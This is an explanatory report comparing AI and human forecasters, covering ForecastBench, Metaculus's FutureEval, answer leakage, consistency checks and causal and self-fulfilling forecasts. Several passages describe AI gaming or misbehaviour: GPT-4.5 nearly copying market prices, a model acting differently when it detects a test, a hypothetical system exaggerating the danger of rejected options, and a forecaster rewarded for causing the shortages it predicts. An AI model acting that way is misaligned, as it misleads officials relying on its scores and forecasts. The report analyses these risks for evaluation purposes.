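The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous contest that compares language models with people. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the contest's design as of October 2025. Every two weeks, ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers are not yet known, so a model cannot have memorised them. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics and fixed templates. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent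 average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The superforecasters answered one batch of questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered later batches, so raw Brier scores, where lower is better, would favor whoever got the easier questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event 60%, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The market scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.09, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.07, which is better than the market's. If the market had given 95% and the forecaster 90%, the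 forecaster's raw score would improve to 0.01, but the adjusted score would be about +0.008, slightly worse than the market's.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill, using the questions that several forecasters answered.

The leaderboard presents the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

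Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and answering 50% every time scores 50%. Flood forecasters A and B, with Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.12, would score 54% and 65%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that did not would favor the correct outcome every time but score only 51%.

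Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that forecasters maximise their expected index by reporting what they believe. A reader doubted this, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would get the best expected index by answering 100%. This does not change the leaderboard's order, because the index ranks forecasters exactly as their average Brier scores do, and forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe.

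### The parity result of July 2026

In March 2026 the superforecasters had an index of 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. Four months later the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

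The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a test can miss a real difference when there is too little data, so these results do not prove equal accuracy. The institute calls them more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

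AI reached parity with the superforecasters in July 2026, earlier than projected. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and Bastani and colleagues projected parity in November 2026. By March 2026 the projected date had slipped to May 2027. Both projections had wide margins of error, and July 2026 fell within them.

The most serious caveat is the age of the human baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, found that 39 superforecasters had made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Their published index on those questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, and the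 pool had become harder. An April figure for people therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with an August figure for AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has criticized the comparison twice. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, whereas even a basic client job would use 16 or more. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the objection is a good one because a government that wanted the best human forecast would hire a team and give it time.

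The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. No results from it appear to be public as of early December, and the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July announcement on 19 November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Good Judgment expects a new round to "merely reset the clock" if the human forecasters again work alone.

### Professionals against bots

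The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season, so the bots aren't compared with old human forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which ten professional forecasters with strong records on the platform faced the bots on 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combined their answers into a team forecast, as it did for the professionals.

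For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates each season's average into a probability. It shows what the bots would have given an event to which the professionals gave 50%, if the gap had been the same on every question.

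| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap from one measurement to the next. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and in neither of the last two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a lead of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Together these figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either side could have a modest real lead, and the high p-value does not mean the teams are almost certainly equal.

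Results also varied by question and by forecaster. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. In summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

The result also does not apply to AI forecasters in general. When Wilson combined all 274 of the summer's bots into one team, it scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten bots had done two years earlier. An agency that bought an ordinary forecasting bot in 2026 because of these headlines could easily get one well below the professional standard.

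Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup open to "forecasters new and experienced" (Metaculus, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer cup, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but has since changed position. In mid-September *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. The fall cup runs until 1 January 2027.

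In the same summer, a bot won the open cup and professionals took the top four individual places in FutureEval. These results do not conflict, because any person can enter the cup, while Metaculus selects its professionals. Finishing first in a big field also takes some luck, so the team comparison is better evidence of skill.

### Inside a forecasting system

According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the systems that do well in these contests usually consist of a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long process of research.

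According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system first splits a question into smaller ones. If the question is whether one country will invade another before June, the smaller ones might be whether the army has called up reserves and how often similar build-ups ended in war. The system then writes search queries, collects recent material and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models make forecasts from what is left, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

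Simpler designs also work fairly well. Metaculus enters its own bots, which search the news, run a prompt about 30 lines long five times, and combine the answers. The prompt includes questions about how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

Developers often correct a system's final probabilities. If events to which it gave 90% have happened only 80% of the time, the developer can lower future forecasts of 90% to 80%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners there make a correction of this kind and also stop their bots from giving extreme answers. Avoiding extremes is prudent because, under the scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0.1% to something that then happens scores 230 points worse than one who gave it 1%.

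Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. The choice of search provider made no consistent difference, but winning bots used more sources, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the rest. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may do more of everything. Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, an ordinary civil servant with a subscription may soon be able to get forecasts of similar quality.

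The design also affects what an official can find out afterwards. A minister who asks why the forecast was 12% can read the reasoning that the models wrote. But the 12% may be the middle of several different forecasts, adjusted by a formula. In that case no single argument led to the number, and rebutting one argument would not show how far the number should move.

### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants in its main contest the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can submit that price as its own forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 nearly did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it returned the price unchanged. Prediction markets are quite accurate, so copying earned it a good score. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not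 mention the problem, and that nobody has explored whether the leading systems forecast independently.

Dominus calculated how an entrant would have scored on market questions by copying market prices. On 11 August 2026, an entrant who submitted every price as shown would have had an index of 70.9, and one who looked up the newer price on the due date would have had 72.3. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Cassi's system may well use market prices, but copying them alone would not have earned that score.

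It is less certain whether anyone beats the market. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of so many entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better only when tested separately from the other entries. Dominus defends testing them this way on the grounds that other people had already singled them out. That defence is fair for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score on what must have been many of the same questions.

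The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying these prices therefore inflates both sides' scores and does not explain why AI has caught up.

Governments mainly need AI forecasts for questions on which nobody trades, since anyone can look up a market price. ForecastBench's results without market prices are discouraging. The institute's own simple models had a median index of 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models had no access to news, however, so the figure is weak evidence about a system like Cassi's. FutureEval is more informative, because its bots could not copy the professionals and still scored within about a point of them.

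### Interest rates and easy questions

*Not So Fast* also summarises a *Financial Times* test, which Good Judgment uses as evidence. The test compared an AI system, the markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the AI from using later knowledge. The AI did about as well as the market but no better. It cited market trackers as a main source in its explanations, and the newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and at times below 90% for the AI.

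This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. Traders stake huge sums on the Federal Reserve's decisions, so even matching the market is hard. The test also covers few decisions, as the Fed normally makes about eight a year. The September example adds little. If the market price implied a 92% chance of the correct outcome, the market's Brier score was 0.006, against a perfect 0 for the superforecasters. If the Fed had decided otherwise, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible.

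The complaint that the questions are too easy is stronger. Good Judgment notes that dataset questions suit a machine that can look up long runs of figures, and so do some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that about half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, meaning the market already considered their outcomes nearly certain. All of ForecastBench's questions so far have also been yes-or-no, though the institute planned to add other kinds in the fall.

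Some tournament questions resemble the ones governments need answered. Ministries want to know about inflation, riots and temperatures, and an AI that matches superforecasters on them is useful. FutureEval also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions on geopolitics, economics, health and many other subjects. In July, before Metaculus published the spring and summer results, Good Judgment praised FutureEval for keeping its human benchmark up to date and pointed out that professional forecasters had led every contest by a large margin.

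Good Judgment also reports that language models have not matched its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Outsiders cannot check this result or the AI firms' private results, so a government choosing between Good Judgment and the AI firms would do well to run a contest on its own questions.

### How much is left to predict

If AI has just matched the best human forecasters, it may soon surpass them, or it may be reaching the same limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple tools. They argued that some error is irreducible because nobody can predict part of the future from the information available.

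The Brier score makes the argument precise. Let p be the best probability anyone could give with the available information, and let f be the actual forecast. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Skill can shrink only the second term. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster, who knows everything there is to know about the question, still scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22, only 0.01 worse.

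However, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and FutureEval's bots have since improved quickly too. This rate can't continue indefinitely. A model that started at the superforecasters' score of 0.081 would reach zero in about five years, and such perfect prediction would be possible only if nothing happened by chance. Scores must therefore level off above zero, but nobody knows whether they will do so just below the human level or far below it.

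Both sides expected AI to reach parity, so parity doesn't show which side is right. There are some hints that people have not reached the limit of predictability. If superforecasters beat market prices, as Dominus's figures tentatively suggest, then at least the crowd's forecasts had room to improve. In hurricane forecasting, AI has already outperformed the official human forecast, although the atmosphere obeys physical laws and supplies far more data than diplomacy does. Alexander reports, and believes, a forecasting company founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Large, audited profits across many such companies would be strong evidence that people have not reached the limit. A single founder's account is weak evidence, since people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it.

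FutureEval could show fairly soon whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this kind of question. They would be wrong if the bots' score rose from about -10 in 2024 to +10 and stayed there for several seasons against professionals who worked as a team and could use AI tools. If the score instead stayed near zero for two or three years while the same models kept improving at other work, they would probably be right. One season is not enough, because with about 100 questions, a lead of less than 4 to 6 points is hard to distinguish from luck.

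If the wall is real, a good team of people will remain a competent check on the AI, and a large disagreement between them will be a reason to look again. If it is not, officials who overrule the AI's forecasts will be wrong more and more often. Even with a wall, governments would have a strong incentive to use AI. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

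### Predicting individual lives

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling on predictive accuracy concerns people's lives rather than public events. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They built their models with part of the data on 15-year-olds, and the organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes they had held back.

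The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Modern machine learning barely improved on a simple formula with four inputs, which an expert could have written beforehand.

The Challenge did not compare machines with human experts, and it is several years old. A larger survey, or a language model that could read a social worker's notes, might do better. But the result fits what Setchi and colleagues found in the probation service, where a complex model was only slightly better than a traditional formula. For risk scores, an AI that outperforms every human analyst may still be a poor predictor in absolute terms. An official who hears only that it is "better than our staff" could easily give it too much weight.

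### Beyond the scoreboard

A tournament needs many questions that resolve soon, and on most of these nothing dramatic happens. In FutureEval's spring round, about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no". Forecasts of the events that governments fear most therefore have little effect on an average score. Suppose one of 99 questions is whether an invasion will take place, and a foreign minister cares about it far more than the rest. If one forecaster gives it 12%, another gives it 60%, and the invasion happens, this question worsens the first forecaster's average Brier score by only about 0.006 relative to the second's. That is less than a third of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

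Tournaments contain too few unprecedented events to show whether people or machines handle them better. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are backward-looking by definition and that people will keep an advantage where data is sparse and conditions are changing. But people also learn from the past, so his argument is not decisive.

Forecasters have a poor record on one rapidly changing subject, the progress of AI. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one by November. A single surprise would prove little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but missing in the same direction every year is harder to excuse. People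 and AI also made the same mistake, so an official who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

Ministers also ask what would happen if they acted. Answering that requires a conditional or causal forecast, which the tournaments described here do not score separately. The tournaments also do not test forecasters who have secret intelligence, which a foreign ministry's own analysts may have.

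Someone also has to decide what to ask. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that AI wrote questions that were ambiguous, relied on data that did not exist or missed the political context that would make an answer useful. The rest of an analyst's job may be even harder for AI, and a forecasting score is poor evidence of how well AI would do it. A system that matches superforecasters might still miss the most important finding in a pile of reports, or rate its own draft above a better one by a person. A government that wants AI to review its analysts' work would have to test for such faults separately.

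## Tests of forecasts that people cannot check themselves

Officials may be able to show that an AI's forecast is bad even if they could not have made a better one. The simplest way is to wait for the outcome and score the forecast. They can also test the system on past events or look for contradictions between its answers. All these tests miss some kinds of error, and they work worst on forecasts of what a policy would achieve.

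### Scoring after the event

Luck easily hides a difference in skill. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 50% while a worse one says 60%. The worse forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. On average it is worse by only 0.01, and detecting a difference that small takes many questions.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that a tester needs about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over market prices. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. These gaps are realistic, since the best AI model trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 in October 2025. A ministry that resolved 50 important questions a year would need seven years to detect the larger advantage and 28 years to detect the smaller, and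 would surely have replaced the model by then.

When a test has few questions, the worse forecaster often scores better. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, and one whose forecasts are off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster scored better about 24% of the time.

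That simulation treated the questions as independent, but real questions are often linked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how such links can reward the wrong forecaster. In its example, all the questions depend on one hidden coin toss, which could stand for an election. Each answer has a two-thirds chance of being "yes" if the toss goes one way and a one-third chance if it goes the other. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who bets on the first outcome says 67% every time, and scores about 0.22 if the bet succeeds and 0.33 if it fails. If two gamblers bet on opposite outcomes, one of them will probably beat the honest forecaster. A government that chooses the forecaster at the top of a league table may therefore choose one who gambled and got lucky.

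More questions would help with all of this, and AI can supply them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI research agents that generated 1,499 varied questions and resolved them several months later. But scoring a forecast still means waiting for the outcome. If an AI forecasts that a pension scheme will run out of money by 2045, the officials who rely on the forecast will have retired before anyone can score it. They could look at the system's record on shorter-term forecasts, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to long ones.

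### Backtesting and leaked answers

Developers avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means asking a system about past events as if they were still to come. A developer might ask a 2026 model to forecast, as if it were June 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year. But the model's training data may include news reports of the outcome.

A trace of the answer in a model's training data is enough to spoil the test. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given an event a 40% chance, and that the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, a three-quarters reduction in error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the same reduction for any initial forecast, assuming that leaked information pulls the forecast towards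 the true outcome.

Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent to use.

Answers can also leak into a test from outside the model. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results, probably because the search engine ranks old pages using data collected since the pandemic began.

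Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include this question because its answer was known by then. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

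Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it has seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only events from after the end of training, which no model could have memorised. Four of the five still failed, because their knowledge of the world was more up to date for the earlier events and they predicted those better.

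Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate fresh knowledge from leaked answers, however many questions the test includes. A tester also needs an outside reference. If the date when training ended is known, a sudden rise in errors at that date points to leakage. The tester can instead compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. Using such references, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison.

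A backtest can be good evidence, but only if the supplier can show how it ruled out leakage. *AI forecasting in 2026* sets a stricter standard. It does not accept backtests as proof that any AI matches superforecasters, and calls for testing the systems in live tournaments.

The town by the river has an easier task because its supplier could retrain a flood model on data up to 2020 and test it on later storms. A large language model retrained this way would be too out of date to stand in for the one the government uses.

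### Contradictions that a beginner can spot

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing models by checking whether their answers are consistent with each other, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. Someone who does not know the right answer to either of two questions may still know that two particular answers cannot both be right.

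Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning, as any beginner can see. They generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela evaluate each one in several orientations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In 0.6% of cases, its evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.25. A beginner could therefore tell that at least one of the evaluations was wrong, but not which one.

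The method also works on judgements about people. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was made worse, an inconsistency that people can recognise without legal training.

For event forecasts, the laws of probability supply the rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten of them. Suppose an AI gives a 12% chance that one country will invade another before June. The foreign minister's staff can ask it related questions and apply rules such as these:

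- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If the AI gives invasion 12%, it must give "no invasion" 88%.
- Conditional probability: P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A and B). If the AI gives a 20% chance that the army will call up its reserves, and a 40% chance of invasion if it does, it must give an 8% chance to both happening.
- Expected evidence: P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B). If the AI gives a 40% chance of invasion with a call-up and 10% without one, the overall chance should be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 16%, not 12%.

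The last answer breaks the rule, so at least one of the AI's four numbers must be wrong. The staff learned this without knowing anything about the army.

### Measuring a contradiction

Small contradictions are common and mostly harmless, so a tester also needs to measure how serious each one is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use the guaranteed profit that a trader could make by betting against the forecaster.

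An AI might give an event a probability of 50% and its negation 60%. If we treat these probabilities as prices, the AI would pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. A trader who sells the AI both tickets collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whether or not the event happens, so the trader makes 10p.

The actual measure uses a slightly different market. A trader who moves the probability of the true outcome from q to p earns ln(p/q). Here the trader moves the event from 50% to r, and its negation from 60% to 1 − r. The AI's second answer implied a 40% chance of the event, so the trader's profits are:

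- if the event happens: ln(r/0.5) + ln(r/0.4)
- if it does not: ln((1 − r)/0.5) + ln((1 − r)/0.6)

These are equal, at about 0.01, when r is about 45%. Paleka and colleagues count any contradiction at least this large as a failure.

This market penalises contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are extreme. An AI that gives an event 89% and its negation 1% is also off by ten percentage points, but its penalty is about 0.057, more than five times as large. The heavier penalty seems right, because mistaking an 11% danger for a 1% danger is a worse error than mistaking 60% for 50%.

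OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions that Paleka and colleagues took from forecasting sites. Newer models handle simple checks better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two of them. One of the two tests whether a model gives bitcoin a lower chance of ending the year above $220,000 than above $200,000.

More demanding tests still find contradictions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chance that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges. They then measured the guaranteed profit per pound staked that a trader could make by betting against each model's forecasts. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation would score 0.05. The models scored between 0.002 and 0.199, and the highest score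 is equivalent to giving about 70% to both an event and its negation.

Andrews and Sarkar also ran experiments on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, one of the more consistent models. It became significantly less consistent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. When the researchers put all 14 questions about a share in a single request, the contradictions almost vanished. This suggests that an overseer should ask related questions in separate sessions, because a system that receives them together can make its answers consistent.

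These checks also work on forecasts of distant events, which people cannot score for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked the same model about share returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found that these forecasts were three to four times less consistent than its forecasts of the next day's returns.

### Consistent but wrong

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across the models they tested, the correlation between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The conditional rule had the highest correlations of any single rule, 0.92 and 0.71. The negation rule was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

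Part of the link arises because more capable models generally do better on tests. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link, a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models, although those models hardly differed in accuracy.

In tests by Paleka and colleagues, repairing contradictions in a model's forecasts did not reliably make them more accurate. They built a forecaster that asks a model related questions, calculates the prices to which the trader would move the model's answers, and reports those prices instead. In the example above, it would replace 50% with 45%. The repaired forecasts obeyed the chosen rules better, but they did not reliably obey other rules better.

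Conversely, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although nobody had trained it for consistency. Consistency may therefore be a by-product of good forecasting. If so, it is useful evidence of good forecasting only while developers are not training for it directly.

A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Suppose the AI lowers its chance of invasion without a call-up from 10% to 5%. The overall chance is now 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 12%, and the AI passes all three checks. If the true chance of invasion is 60%, however, the AI's expected Brier score is 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%. A rival that gave 55% to invasion and 50% to no invasion would fail the negation check, but the minister would be much better off with it, because its 55%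 forecast for invasion would have an expected score of 0.24.

Fluri and colleagues warn that a system may still have faults even if tests find no contradictions. Any test may also give misleading results if a model detects signs that it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

### What would happen if we acted?

Ministers choosing a policy need a causal forecast of its effects. A conditional forecast, the probability of one event given another, can look like a causal forecast when it is not.

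Suppose the council looks back on 100 storms:

| Storm | Council's decision | Number of storms | Storms with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Evacuated | 16 | 4 |
| Dangerous | Stayed | 4 | 3 |
| Mild | Evacuated | 4 | 0 |
| Mild | Stayed | 76 | 0 |

Evacuating during a dangerous storm cut the chance of deaths from 75% to 25%. But the council mostly evacuated when the storm was dangerous, so people died in a larger share of storms when the town evacuated (4 of 20, or 20%) than when it stayed (3 of 80, or about 4%). An AI that forecast a 20% chance of deaths if the town evacuates and 4% if it stays would be perfectly calibrated. An official who took these forecasts as the effects of evacuating and staying would keep everyone at home.

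Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will probably be bad if the Democrats win an election. The forecast may be correct only because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad, so it does not show that electing them would harm the economy.

Causal forecasts are also much harder to score, because the outcome of the rejected option never happens. Suppose an AI forecasts a 10% chance of war if the government imposes sanctions and a 60% chance if it does not. The government imposes sanctions and there is no war. The 10% forecast looks good, but nobody will ever know whether the 60% forecast, which justified the sanctions, was reasonable. A system that exaggerated the danger of every option it advised against could keep an excellent record.

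A government can sometimes avoid this problem by trying a policy in some places and not others. If the ministry had run a pilot before the 2014 probation reform, it could have compared areas with and without the changes. A government cannot test sanctions this way, because it cannot choose at random which rivals to sanction.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand the conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, so officials can buy them even though no one has yet shown how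 good they are.

A forecaster could approach causal questions by making many conditional forecasts that also specify other important factors, such as whether there is a war or the economy was already weak. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. According to Alexander, at least one company does something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The approach would fail if the forecaster left out an important factor, as the council's AI left out the danger of the storm.

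### Replaying history in a game

The Forecasting Research Institute has found a setting in which testers can see the rejected option. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers run a game to turn 60 and save it.
2. They give the forecaster a report on the state of the world, with tables of each civilisation's cities, money and technology.
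3. The forecaster answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.
4. The researchers continue the game and score the answers.
5. For a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing, and run the altered copy as well.

Lee and colleagues have so far tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Because they make the change themselves, it cannot be a symptom of something else, as the evacuations were. In a control run with Claude Opus 4.5, conditional wording that described no real change barely affected the model's score. They take this as a sign that models respond to the change itself and not just to the word "if". They call these results demonstrations, and the study does not establish how good AI is at causal forecasting.

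The game has produced clearer evidence about long-range forecasts. Across nine models, mostly from 2025, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The models also underestimated how badly things could go. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model estimated the level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, about half the treasuries fell below that level.

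Replays could also remove much of the luck from scoring. If the researchers ran the same saved game 1,000 times and a city fell in 300 of those runs, they could compare a forecast with 30% instead of with a single outcome. Lee and colleagues propose this as an extension.

Freeciv is much simpler than diplomacy, so a model that predicts the game well may still predict governments badly. Alexander's argument for using it is only that if AI does much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones in the game, it may do so in the real world too. Even that comparison could be unreliable, because the game's civilisations follow fixed rules and never see the forecasts, whereas real governments and citizens read forecasts and react to them.

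### Forecasts that make themselves true

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Such a prediction can be impossible to score.

Suppose a government publishes an AI's forecast of fuel shortages whenever refinery workers go on strike. If the forecast is 20%, drivers buy fuel as usual, and one strike in five leads to a shortage. If it is 95%, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and 19 strikes in 20 lead to a shortage. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier score is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the 95% forecast scores better even though it would cause about 15 extra shortages over 20 strikes. A developer who rewarded the AI for its Brier score on published forecasts would therefore be rewarding it for causing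 shortages.

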